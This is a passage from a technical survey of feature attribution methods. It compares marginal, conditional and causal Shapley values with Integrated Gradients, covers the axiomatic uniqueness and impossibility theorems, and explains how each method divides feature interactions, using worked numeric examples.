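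Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal average with a causal argument that distinguishes a person's real properties from the numbers entered into the program. Although people's height and weight are related, changing the number entered for height leaves the number for weight as it was, and both numbers are causes of the output. To find the effect of setting some inputs, we should therefore let the rest vary as they usually do, without conditioning on the ones we set. This is the marginal average, and computing it requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the program.

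On this view, the marginal average is the correct one to use, and attempts to improve on it were a mistake. Lundberg and Lee had used it only as an approximation to the conditional average.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice between the marginal and conditional averages depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was in the data but not in the model. It received no credit under the marginal average and received some under the conditional average because it correlates with features the model uses. That credit is an error if we want to know what the model computes, but it could help detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a feature its designers deliberately left out.

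They then tested both versions on two tasks, the first of which used a linear model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, then set up to ten of them to their average values, one after another. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster. This was almost bound to happen, since in a linear model a feature's marginal score is the change from setting it to its average.

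The second task used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients. Chen, Janizek and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes, then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. Ranking genes by conditional scores recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal scores, because conditional scores also credit genes that the model left out. A biologist choosing genes for further experiments would prefer the conditional scores. Fitting an elastic net instead of a Lasso also worked, because an elastic net spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, so the marginal scores spread the credit too.

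Covert and colleagues defend the conditional average on different grounds. They treat v(S) as a prediction from incomplete information, and prove that only the conditional average makes all these predictions consistent with the model, the data distribution and the laws of probability.

The symptom example shows a problem with the marginal average. Suppose half of all patients have both symptoms and half have neither, so the average score is 1. If we know only whether a patient has a fever, the marginal average gives v = 3.5 for a patient with a fever and v = 2.5 for one without. Half the patients have a fever, so these two predictions should average 1, but they average 3. This is a good reason to prefer the conditional average for measuring how informative each feature is. It does not answer Janzing and colleagues, who want to know how the program reacts to its inputs.

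### Unnatural inputs

The marginal average is unreliable here because it includes patients with only one symptom, who do not exist in this population. A fixed reference has the same problem, and Integrated Gradients also computes gradients at blends of two inputs that may resemble neither. The model had no training data for such inputs, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary.

These outputs can dominate the scores. In the same population, the marginal and conditional averages both give each symptom a score of 0.5. If the model returned 100 instead of 5 for a patient with only a fever, no real patient's prediction would change, and the conditional scores would stay at 0.5. But the marginal scores would become 24.25 for fever and −23.25 for cough.

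*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that tends to label any picture with many random black pixels as a dog. Blacking out pixels to explain its prediction for a photograph of a dog partly measures this tendency. The paper also notes that people can exploit a model's behaviour on unnatural inputs to make its attributions deliberately misleading.

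*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) concludes from such problems that explanations should use only realistic inputs. However, the output of 100 is a real property of the model. If a patient with only a fever arrives, the model will return 100, and the conditional scores would have given no warning.

The conditional average is also hard to compute, because it requires a separate distribution for every set of features. One can estimate it by averaging over the training examples that match the input on the features in S, but if the features are continuous, usually no other example matches exactly. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when no other example shares any of the input's feature values, the first feature in each order receives all the credit, so all the features get equal scores whatever the model does.

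Conditional scores that rely on exact matches proved fragile on data from 442 diabetes patients. A linear model used only three of the ten features, but the other seven also received conditional scores. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Counting near matches as matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match must be.

Most practical methods estimate the conditional average with another model. Some assume that the features follow a normal distribution. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* instead trains a network either to fill in realistic values for absent features or to predict v(S) directly. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* uses large networks already trained on many tables. Any errors in the added model become part of the explanation, whereas the marginal average needs only the original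 model and some data.

### Causal variants

Janzing and colleagues set aside causes in the outside world, but other researchers want the scores to reflect them. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) replaces conditioning with intervention, defining v(S) as the model's average output if someone intervened in the real world to set the features in S to their values, and any features they affect changed in response. Asymmetric Shapley values keep the conditional average but use only feature orders in which causes come before their effects.

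For the model f = x₁ and the input (1, 1), the scores of x₁ and x₂ now depend on why the two features are equal:

| Version | x₁ causes x₂ | x₂ causes x₁ | Something else causes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Causal | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 and 0 |
| Asymmetric | 0.5 and 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

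If x₂ causes x₁, forcing x₂ to 1 also makes x₁ equal to 1, so the causal version gives x₂ credit even though the model does not use x₂. It gives x₂ no credit if x₁ causes x₂, because forcing x₂ then has no effect on x₁.

Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, study a version that explains an outcome in the world, such as a patient's pain, instead of a model's output. They speed up the computation by grouping sets of features whose interventions have the same effect. For example, if x₁ affects the outcome only through x₃, fixing both has the same effect as fixing x₃ alone. Grouping reduces the number of evaluations from 2ⁿ to the number of groups, which can be as low as about n in a favourable causal graph. They also prove that if the data and the graph determine the effect of intervening on each single feature, then the data and the graph also determine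 the effect of intervening on any set of features.

Outcomes that cause the features need a different approach. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a blood glucose test for diabetes, taken after the patient has eaten breakfast:

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise

where diabetes is 1 or 0. Without noise, a reading of 125 fits a patient with diabetes who ate no carbohydrates, or a healthy patient who ate 100 units. A large breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely for a given reading, and carbohydrates get a negative conditional Shapley value when intake is high. Someone could easily misread this as evidence that a big breakfast protects against diabetes.

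Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring and intervene only on the others. Carbohydrates then score 0, while glucose keeps its credit, including the part that comes from correcting the reading for breakfast. Intervening on every feature would make all the scores 0, because changing the breakfast or the glucose does not change whether the patient has diabetes. In a second simulated example, the conditional version gave a high body mass index a negative score for diabetes, and their version gave it a positive one.

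Their method corrects a conclusion about diabetes. The negative score already describes a good predictive model correctly, because such a model would lower its estimate after learning that the patient ate a large breakfast.

In *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) criticize all four versions in the table for how they handle cases where x₁ affects the output both directly and through x₂. The marginal version misses the indirect effect. The conditional version gives x₂ credit for its cause, x₁, and they object to the causal version for a similar reason. The asymmetric version always adds x₁ first, so x₁ never gets credit for what it contributes once x₂ is present. Their method, DAG-SHAP, scores each arrow in the causal graph instead of each feature to separate the direct and indirect effects.

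All of these causal variants require a causal graph, or at least a causal ordering of the features, and the data alone rarely determine one. A causal graph is even harder to specify for images because, as Martin and Haufe note, its variables need a fixed meaning, and the same pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next.

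## Whether axioms single out one correct attribution

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value are each claimed, in a uniqueness theorem, to be the only method that satisfies a set of reasonable requirements, called axioms. Yet the two methods can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two features, x₁ and x₂, with an input of (1, 3) and a reference input of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, while the Shapley value gives each feature 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss this example in their 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients and concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

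### The 2017 argument for Integrated Gradients

The first of the argument's two premises is that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, dummy (a feature the function ignores scores 0) and linearity. Linearity means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

The second premise is that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. Two features are symmetric if swapping their values never changes the output. A path preserves symmetry if symmetric features get equal scores whenever their values are equal to each other in both the input and the reference input.

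Both premises are false as stated. Sundararajan and colleagues took the first from Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing, the problem of dividing a project's cost among people with different demands. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) shows that the theorem does not apply to deep networks. In a cost-sharing problem, a larger demand never lowers the total cost, and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so its attribution scores must be allowed to be negative. Allowing negative scores also allows methods that use paths that double back, which Friedman's theorem excludes.

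The model ab outputs 1 only for a patient with both fever and cough. One path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises fever to 1, then cough, then lowers fever to 0, then cough, and finally raises both together in a straight line. Fever loses 1 when it falls, because cough is 1 at that point, and gains 1/2 on the last stretch, so its score is −1/2 and the score of cough is 3/2. Attribution along this path satisfies all four axioms, but it gives fever a negative score in a model where fever never lowers the output. This cannot happen on a path where neither symptom ever decreases, or with an average of such paths.

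A path that doubles back can also break sensitivity. It may change a feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input, and that feature can then receive attribution that should go to the one that differs. Completeness therefore guarantees sensitivity for Integrated Gradients, but not for every complete method.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the first premise with the axiom of non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature get a negative score if the output never falls as features move from their reference values towards their input values. They prove that, for smooth functions, the methods satisfying this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. To prove this, they add a steep enough linear function to the model to make the output non-decreasing, apply Friedman's theorem, and then use linearity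 to subtract the added function.

The repaired result does not favour Integrated Gradients over the Shapley value, because the Shapley value is also an average over such paths. It uses one path for each order in which the features can be changed one at a time.

Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, refute the second premise. Symmetry says nothing about features whose values differ, so the path may bend whenever they do. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give a simple example for two features between 0 and 1, in which feature i follows

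x'ᵢ + (xᵢ − x'ᵢ) × t^((xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²)

If both features have the same distance to cover, the path is straight. From (0, 0) to (1, 1/2), however, x₂ covers most of its distance near the start. For the model x₁x₂, this path gives 0.4 to x₁ and 0.1 to x₂, while the straight line gives 0.25 to each. The method still preserves symmetry, which requires equal scores only when the two features have equal input values.

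Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that their guided path also preserves symmetry. But that path depends on the model, so Guided Integrated Gradients is not a path method in the theorem's sense and need not satisfy linearity. Lerma and Lucas acknowledge that their counterexample is artificial, and they would keep using straight lines unless there is a justification for changing. Simplicity may be a good reason to use the straight line, but it does not make the straight line unique.

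### The repaired theorems

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn published correct versions in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. One version adds affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when we change a feature's unit or zero point, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The curved path violates this. If we halve the unit of x₂, the input (1, 1/2) becomes (1, 1), and the scores change from 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.25 each.

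With this axiom, symmetry forces the path to be a straight line. If every feature differs between the reference and the input, we can choose units in which all the reference values are 0 and all the input values are 1. Symmetry then requires all the features to change together, and converting back to the original units gives the straight line from the reference to the input. But the theorem considers only methods that use a single path, which excludes the Shapley value by assumption. The main argument for this restriction is that one path takes less computation than many.

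The other characterizations do not assume a path. One uses proportionality, which requires each score to be proportional to its feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference input is all zeros. The axiom comes from cost sharing, where it is natural to pay investors in proportion to what they put in if the return depends only on the total. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example (x₁ + x₂)³ with the input (5, 1). Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley value divides it into 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn acknowledge that proportionality seems at first more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining models.

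Another characterization uses symmetric monotonicity. If one model never rises faster with feature i than another model rises with feature j, then the score per unit of change in i in the first model must not exceed the score per unit of change in j in the second. A feature that does not change must score 0.

The models x₁x₂² and x₂³/3 show how this separates the two methods. The derivative of the first with respect to x₁ and the derivative of the second with respect to x₂ are both x₂². For a change from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ in the first model and x₂ in the second must therefore get the same score. Integrated Gradients gives both 1/3, but the Shapley value gives 1/2 to x₁ in the first model and 1/3 to x₂ in the second.

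The last characterization starts from a rule that divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents. If the model is x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ and the reference input is all zeros, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ 100/101 of the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. The rule extends to other smooth functions through their Taylor approximations, which are sums of such products.

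| Integrated Gradients is the only | Axioms |
|---|---|
| Method with a single path that never doubles back | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Attribution method | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Attribution method | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
| Attribution method | The rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation |

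The first two results also cover ReLU networks wherever the integral exists. The third does too if we also require non-decreasing positivity. The fourth holds only for functions with a convergent Taylor series.

Someone who prefers the Shapley value can choose other axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that, for a fixed reference input, it is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and demand monotonicity. Demand monotonicity means that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its score. Their proof adapts a cost-sharing theorem, using a step that Lundstrom and colleagues found invalid, but the two sets of axioms do conflict. Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity when the function is min(x₁, x₂), for example. At the input (1, 0.9), it gives x₂ a score of 0.9. If x₂ rises to 1.1, its score drops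 to 0, because x₁ is now smaller. The Shapley value of x₂ rises from 0.45 to 0.5.

Integrated Gradients violates demand monotonicity and the Shapley value violates proportionality, though both axioms sound reasonable. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method. They suggest using the less common axioms to decide when Integrated Gradients is preferable.

### What the Shapley theorem leaves open

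*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents the classical proof that the Shapley value is unique and shows why linearity matters so much. In the symptom example, the value function is the sum of three simpler ones. The first adds 5 if fever is present, the second adds 5 if cough is present, and the third subtracts 8 if both are. In the first, cough is a dummy, so fever gets all 5. In the second, fever is a dummy and gets 0. In the third, the symptoms are interchangeable, so each gets −4. By linearity, fever's total score is 5 + 0 − 4 = 1. Every value function can be written as a sum of functions like these, each adding a fixed amount only when all the features in a particular group are present, so only one attribution satisfies the axioms.

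*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) restores the symmetry condition missing from the SHAP theorem and proves the theorem using restricted versions of symmetry and consistency. The proof still assumes a fixed rule for removing features.

Sundararajan and Najmi argue that this assumption makes the uniqueness result meaningless in practice, because researchers use many different value functions and get very different scores. The axioms also constrain how the scores depend on the value function v, not on the model f that the user wants to understand. The conditional average can therefore credit a feature that f ignores.

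They report that linearity can fail for f in the same way. In their example, y scores 22.5 in a model that uses only y. When they add a second model that uses only x, the score of y drops to 13.25 because the combined model divides the credit between two features. If x counts as a feature of the first model from the start, y scores 11.25 there and 2 in the second model, which add up to 13.25. The scores therefore depend on which features we list, even when the same rule defines v for every model.

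*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) makes this point with a duplicate feature. In the symptom example, suppose we use the conditional average in a population where almost everyone is healthy and the symptoms are independent. With two features, each symptom scores about 1. If we add a column for high temperature that always agrees with fever, cough comes first in a third of the orders and adds 5. In the other orders it follows fever, high temperature or both, and adds −3. Its score falls to 5/3 − 2 = −1/3, while fever and high temperature get 7/6 each. The added column contains no new information, but it changes the sign of cough's score.

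Attributions also depend on which model output we explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, find that explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes-or-no decision can differ in the sign of a feature's score and in which feature is most important.

The theorem still determines how to divide the credit once someone has fixed the features, the output and the value function. Sundararajan and Najmi keep the Shapley value for this reason, but recommend an explicit reference input, so that the choice is visible and can suit the user. For example, they suggest comparing a rejected loan applicant with a reference of the same age, so that the credit goes to features the applicant can change.

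### Whether additivity suits human explanations

Kumar and colleagues also doubt the linearity axiom. Game theorists usually state it in a weaker form called additivity, which requires the scores for the sum of two games to equal the sum of the scores for each. Kumar and colleagues cite Osborne and Rubinstein's textbook, which describes additivity as mathematically convenient but less innocuous than the other axioms, since the sum of two games has no obvious meaning.

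Their example is a product of independent features, each with an average of 0. If any feature is absent, the expected output is 0, so only the complete set can have a nonzero value. Each feature therefore gets an equal share of the output, regardless of its own value. With two features, x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 1/2.

A defender of the Shapley value can answer that replacing either factor with its average makes the output 0, so both are equally necessary. Integrated Gradients with a reference of zeros also gives each factor half, so the objection is not specific to the Shapley value. Kumar and colleagues concede that additivity is needed for additive models. Without it, an acceptable rule could give unused features 0 and divide the total equally among the others, even in a linear model whose coefficients differ.

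Kumar and colleagues' second objection concerns what people expect from an explanation. According to research they cite, people usually explain why one thing happened rather than another. Standard SHAP scores explain why an output differs from the average output, but there may be no input that produces that average. Comparing against a single reference input avoids this problem, but Kumar and colleagues respond that the score still averages over many partial changes, so it does not show the effect of any particular action.

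People also pick out certain causes instead of dividing credit among all of them. Kumar and colleagues describe a beetle that grows longer wings at a certain temperature if it has either of two mutations. If a beetle has both mutations, people would name the temperature as the cause, because neither mutation was necessary. Relative to a baseline where all three factors are absent, the Shapley values are 2/3 for temperature and 1/6 for each mutation. This ranking matches people's judgment, but it gives a third of the credit to the mutations, which people would leave out. This is a reason to present the scores selectively, but it does not show that another way of dividing the credit would be more accurate.

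### The impossibility theorem

The axioms do not specify what a user may conclude from a score. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that features irrelevant to a prediction can have nonzero Shapley values, while relevant ones can have a value of 0. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticizes SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients for giving importance to variables with no statistical link to the outcome, like the carbohydrates in the diabetes example. Such a score can still describe the model correctly, as it does in that example.

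*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) proves a more general result. It considers a user who wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a set distance of its current value. The user must choose between two hypotheses, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls, using only the attribution.

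A decision rule is judged by its chance of being right in two worst cases: the least favourable model under the first hypothesis and the least favourable model under the second. A user who ignores the attribution and picks the first hypothesis with probability 0.7 has chances of 0.7 and 0.3, which add up to 1. The theorem shows that if the method is complete and linear and the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule based on the attribution can improve on such guessing.

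Suppose two models each have a single feature, x, with a reference value of 0 and an input value of 1. The first model outputs x. The second model's output rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. Both outputs are 1 higher at the input than at the reference, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. But just below x = 1, increasing x raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Linearity extends this to models that are sums of functions of one feature each, because it makes each feature's score depend only on that feature's function.

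The theorem requires the feature to take a continuous range of values around the input, and the reference to lie at least partly outside the neighbourhood being studied. The model class must also be able to combine any local behaviour of interest with suitable changes in slope elsewhere, as ReLU networks of reasonable size can.

A positive score does not imply that raising the feature would raise the output. In the symptom example, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give fever a score of 1, but the output falls as fever rises towards 1 in a patient with a full cough. A score of 0 also does not imply that the output is insensitive to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials because it treated eligibility criteria with Shapley values near 0 as having no effect on the survival results.

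The theorem applies to questions such as whether an applicant should raise or lower a particular number, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. It does not apply to linear models, whose coefficients can be recovered from the scores. For very small changes, the effect can be read directly from the gradient, although this can fail over larger distances. A user who knows something about the model beyond its attribution may also do better than guessing. The theorem does not address whether an attribution divides the difference between f(x) and f(x') well, which is what completeness was meant for.

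The result concerns worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues show that the methods can also fail on average, both for random polynomials and in experiments on eight datasets. They recommend defining the question first and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, to learn whether the watermark matters, one can vary it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP satisfy both of the theorem's axioms, and the impossibility concerns what a user can infer from their scores. Later papers have sometimes described the theorem inaccurately. Sarpong and Commey, for example, summarise it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

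*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the result unsurprising because a linear explanation obviously cannot capture a highly nonlinear model. But the model that rises and then falls is not highly nonlinear, since it has only two linear pieces. *Sum-of-Parts* separately proves that attribution can fail with a single group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. It also criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for suggesting no clear way forward, but they do advise querying the model.

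### Attributions as local approximations

In 2022, Tessa Han, Suraj Srinivas and Himabindu Lakkaraju offered another way to compare the methods, treating an attribution as a simple model that approximates the original model in some neighbourhood of inputs. Many methods then differ only in the neighbourhood and the loss, the measure of error they minimise. LIME and KernelSHAP, for example, share a loss but weight the altered inputs differently. Integrated Gradients fits slopes instead. Its score of 1 for fever is the constant with the smallest average squared distance from the slope, 5 − 8t, along the path.

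Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju also prove a "no free lunch" theorem that no method can be best in every neighbourhood. If the original model is too complex for the simple model to match everywhere, an explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must be inaccurate in another.

In the symptom example, any additive explanation must be off by at least 2 for at least one patient. Such an explanation has an intercept and one score per symptom, so its predictions for the patient with neither symptom and the patient with both must have the same sum as its predictions for the two patients with one symptom each. The model's outputs add up to 2 for the first pair and 10 for the second. The errors for the four patients must account for this difference of 8, so they average at least 2 in size.

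| Method | Intercept | Score of each symptom | Error with neither | Error with fever only | Error with cough only | Error with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, very narrow kernel | 8 | −3 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, equal weights | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| KernelSHAP | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Each method is best for a different purpose. The narrow kernel correctly predicts what happens if this patient loses one symptom, KernelSHAP accounts for the difference between this patient and a healthy one, and equal weights keep the largest error as small as possible. Sarpong and Commey infer from the function-approximation view that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. But the total error in each row is 8, and no choice of axioms can reduce it while the explanation has only one score per symptom.

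## What an interaction is and how first-order methods divide it

No additive explanation fits every patient in the symptom example, because fever adds 5 to the score without a cough and −3 with one. The interaction is the difference between these two effects:

(v(both) − v(cough)) − (v(fever) − v(none)) = −3 − 5 = −8

Without the brackets, this is the general definition for two features:

interaction = v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(none)

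The formula is symmetric in the features, so starting from cough also gives −8. Medical statisticians use the same formula. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* applies it to the response rates of patients who receive both treatments, either one alone, or neither.

A feature's main effect is its effect when it is the only feature present, which is 5 for each symptom. The patient's score of 2 is therefore 0 + 5 + 5 − 8.

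### Larger groups

The Möbius transform extends this definition to a group S of any size:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) × v(T)

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For a single feature, m(S) is the main effect, and for a pair it is the interaction defined above. In general, m(S) is what remains of v(S) after we subtract the terms of all smaller subsets of S, so the terms of all subsets of S add up to v(S). Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends, after John Harsanyi's 1963 work.

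*Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) uses the example of a majority vote among three people. The output is 1 if at least two vote yes, and 0 otherwise. A single yes vote leaves the output at 0, so the main effects are 0. Two yes votes raise it to 1, so each pair has a term of 1. If all three vote yes, the pair terms sum to 3 but the output is only 1, so the group of three has a term of −2.

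With more than two features, the interaction between a pair can depend on the others. Take a majority vote among three people. If the third person votes no, the first two have an interaction of 1, because the vote passes only if both say yes. If the third votes yes, their interaction is −1, because a yes from either one is enough. The Möbius transform uses the first value, since it treats everyone outside the group as absent. Shapley interaction indices average over both cases.

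Even simple models can have interactions of every size. *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) derives the interaction terms for models in which each feature multiplies the output. If the output starts at 1 and feature i multiplies it by aᵢ, the term of a group is the product of aᵢ − 1 over its members. With three features that each double the output, all seven nonempty groups have a term of 1, and together these terms account for the rise in output from 1 to 8.

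### The mixed second derivative

For continuous features, the counterpart is the mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂a∂b, the rate at which the slope for one feature changes as the other increases. In the symptom function, 5a + 5b − 8ab, this derivative is −8 everywhere. It equals the interaction here because the function is linear in each variable when the other is fixed.

For other functions, the mixed derivative varies from point to point, and the interaction between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is its average over the square between them. Adding 6ab(1 − a) to the symptom function leaves the interaction at −8 but changes the mixed derivative to −2 − 12a, which is −2 at the reference input and −14 at the patient's input. Integrated Hessians takes a weighted average of such derivatives along a path.

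### Where the −8 goes

A first-order method has no separate score for the interaction, so each symptom's score is its main effect of 5 plus some share of the −8.

| Method | Share of the −8 given to each symptom | Score of each symptom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| LIME | p | 5 − 8p | 10 − 16p |
| Gradient times input | 1 | −3 | −6 |

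The attributions sum to the correct total of 2 only if the shares of the interaction add up to 1. LIME's shares add up to 1 only when p = 1/2, and gradient times input counts the interaction twice.

The same formula gives all four rows. Take the multilinear extension of the value function, and set every feature to the same value t. As *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) shows, the derivative for feature i is then

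Σ m(S) × t^(|S| − 1)

where the sum runs over all groups S that contain i. In the symptom example, this is 5 − 8t. Setting t to 1 gives gradient times input, and setting it to p gives LIME's score. Averaging over t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value, and also Integrated Gradients if the model is itself multilinear. The average of t^(s − 1) is 1/s, so each of the s members of a group gets an equal share.

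Marichal and Mathonet prove that in LIME's kind of regression, when the weights correspond to keeping each feature independently with probability p, each member of a group of s features gets a share p^(s − 1) of the group's interaction. Garreau and Mardaoui's detector is a single interaction among q segments, and p is 1/2, so each segment scored about 1/2^(q−1).

Counting interactions more than once can also hide every feature's contribution. In the majority vote with three yes votes, gradient times input gives each person 1 for each of their two pairs and −2 for the group of three, which totals 0. Occlusion also gives everyone 0, because removing one yes vote leaves two, which is still a majority. The Shapley value gives each person 1/3.

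### Where Shapley values and Integrated Gradients differ

The Shapley value and Integrated Gradients can divide the same interaction differently if the model is not multilinear. In the earlier example of min(x₁, x₂), suppose the reference input is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Changing either feature alone from its reference value leaves the output at 0, so there are no main effects and the whole output of 1 is an interaction. The Shapley value divides it equally between the two features. Integrated Gradients gives it all to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature throughout the path and so the only one with a nonzero slope.

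Suppose each cake needs one unit of flour and one of sugar, and a baker has one unit of flour and three of sugar. Integrated Gradients credits only the flour, because flour limits the number of cakes all along the path. The Shapley value also credits the sugar, because there would be no cake without it.

The slopes along the path also explain why, with a reference of zeros, Integrated Gradients divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents. For x₁x₂² on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the slopes are t² for x₁ and 2t² for x₂, which average to 1/3 and 2/3. The Shapley value gives 1/2 to each.

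The same rules account for the earlier attributions for (x₁ + x₂)³ at the input (5, 1), which were 180 and 36 for Integrated Gradients and 170 and 46 for the Shapley value. The main effects are 125 and 1, and the interaction is 90. The Shapley value gives each feature 45 of it. Integrated Gradients divides its two parts separately:

| Part of the interaction | Value | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
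| 3x₁²x₂ | 75 | 50 | 25 |
| 3x₁x₂² | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 55 | 35 |

Gradient times input multiplies a product term by each feature's exponent but doesn't divide by the sum of the exponents. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* shows that, for x₁x₂², it assigns the term's full value to x₁ and twice that value to x₂, so the attributions add up to three times the interaction.

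In *Distributing Synergy Functions*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) find an equal split of x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ unsophisticated and consider a split in proportion to the exponents fairer. But the exponents depend on how the data is recorded. If x₂ is the side of a square and the data lists the area instead, x₁x₂² becomes x₁ times the area, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature half instead of giving x₂ two thirds. The Shapley values do not change, because they use only the outputs with each feature fully present or absent.

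In *Aumann-SHAP*, Belahcen and Mussard (2026) examined how much this choice matters in practice. Their method breaks each feature's change into small steps and computes the Shapley value of every step. It divides each interaction equally when each feature has one step, and its shares approach those of Integrated Gradients as the number of steps grows. On a dataset of German loan applicants, taking the path into account changed the ranking of features in 12.3% of cases. On heart disease data, it changed a cholesterol score from positive to negative. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive score an error, but this assumes that the path-based division is correct.

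Categorical features often have no meaningful values between their categories. For such features, Belahcen and Mussard interpolate the model's output linearly. If every feature in a group is of this kind, the shares are equal again.

### Methods as rules for division

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe attribution methods by how they divide interactions. They call a function a pure interaction of a group of features if it depends on exactly those features and is 0 whenever any of them has its reference value. With a reference of zeros, −8ab is a pure interaction of fever and cough. If we count main effects as interactions of one feature and allow a constant term, every model splits into pure interactions in exactly one way. For example, 4 + x₁² + sin x₂ + x₁x₂² consists of a constant, two main effects and one interaction.

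They prove that this is the only full list of interactions that meets four conditions:

- The terms add up to f(x) − f(x').
- A group has no interaction if the model ignores one of its members.
- Adding a function in which a group has no interaction leaves that group's term unchanged.
- A group has no interaction if its features never affect the output while all the others have their reference values.

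Choosing the output and the reference input leaves only the question of how to divide the terms. The Shapley value is the only linear attribution method that divides every pure interaction equally among the features involved.

The earlier characterization of Integrated Gradients by how it scores products of powers is one case of a more general result. If a method is linear, and its scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations approach its scores for the model, its scores for products of powers determine all its other scores. ReLU networks have no Taylor series, but smooth functions that have one can approximate them closely. The result also covers methods that score pairs of features, which still have to divide up interactions that involve three or more features.

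Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, apply the same idea to more methods. They expand the model around the reference input and prove that the Möbius term of a group is the sum of all the Taylor terms that involve exactly its features. They then work out what share of each term every method gives to each feature:

| Treatment of an interaction | Methods |
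|---|---|
| Equal shares for the members | Shapley value, DeepSHAP |
| Shares in proportion to the exponents | Integrated Gradients, expected gradients, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule |
| The whole interaction to every member | Occlusion of single features, prediction difference (occlusion averaged over replacement values) |
| Some credit to features outside the group | Occlusion of patches, deep Taylor decomposition, one version of LRP |
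| Left out | Gradient times input, Grad-CAM, another version of LRP |

The fourteenth method, a second DeepLIFT rule, treats positive and negative contributions separately.

The last row differs from the earlier result, in which gradient times input assigned each symptom the whole −8, because Deng and colleagues expand this method around the input instead of the reference. For the patient with both symptoms, removing either one raises the score by 3, and removing both also adds the interaction of −8, which brings the score down to 0. Gradient times input uses only the two slopes, so it leaves out this −8 and gives each symptom a score of −3. In the expansion around the healthy patient, the same −3 is the symptom's own effect of 5 plus the whole interaction of −8.

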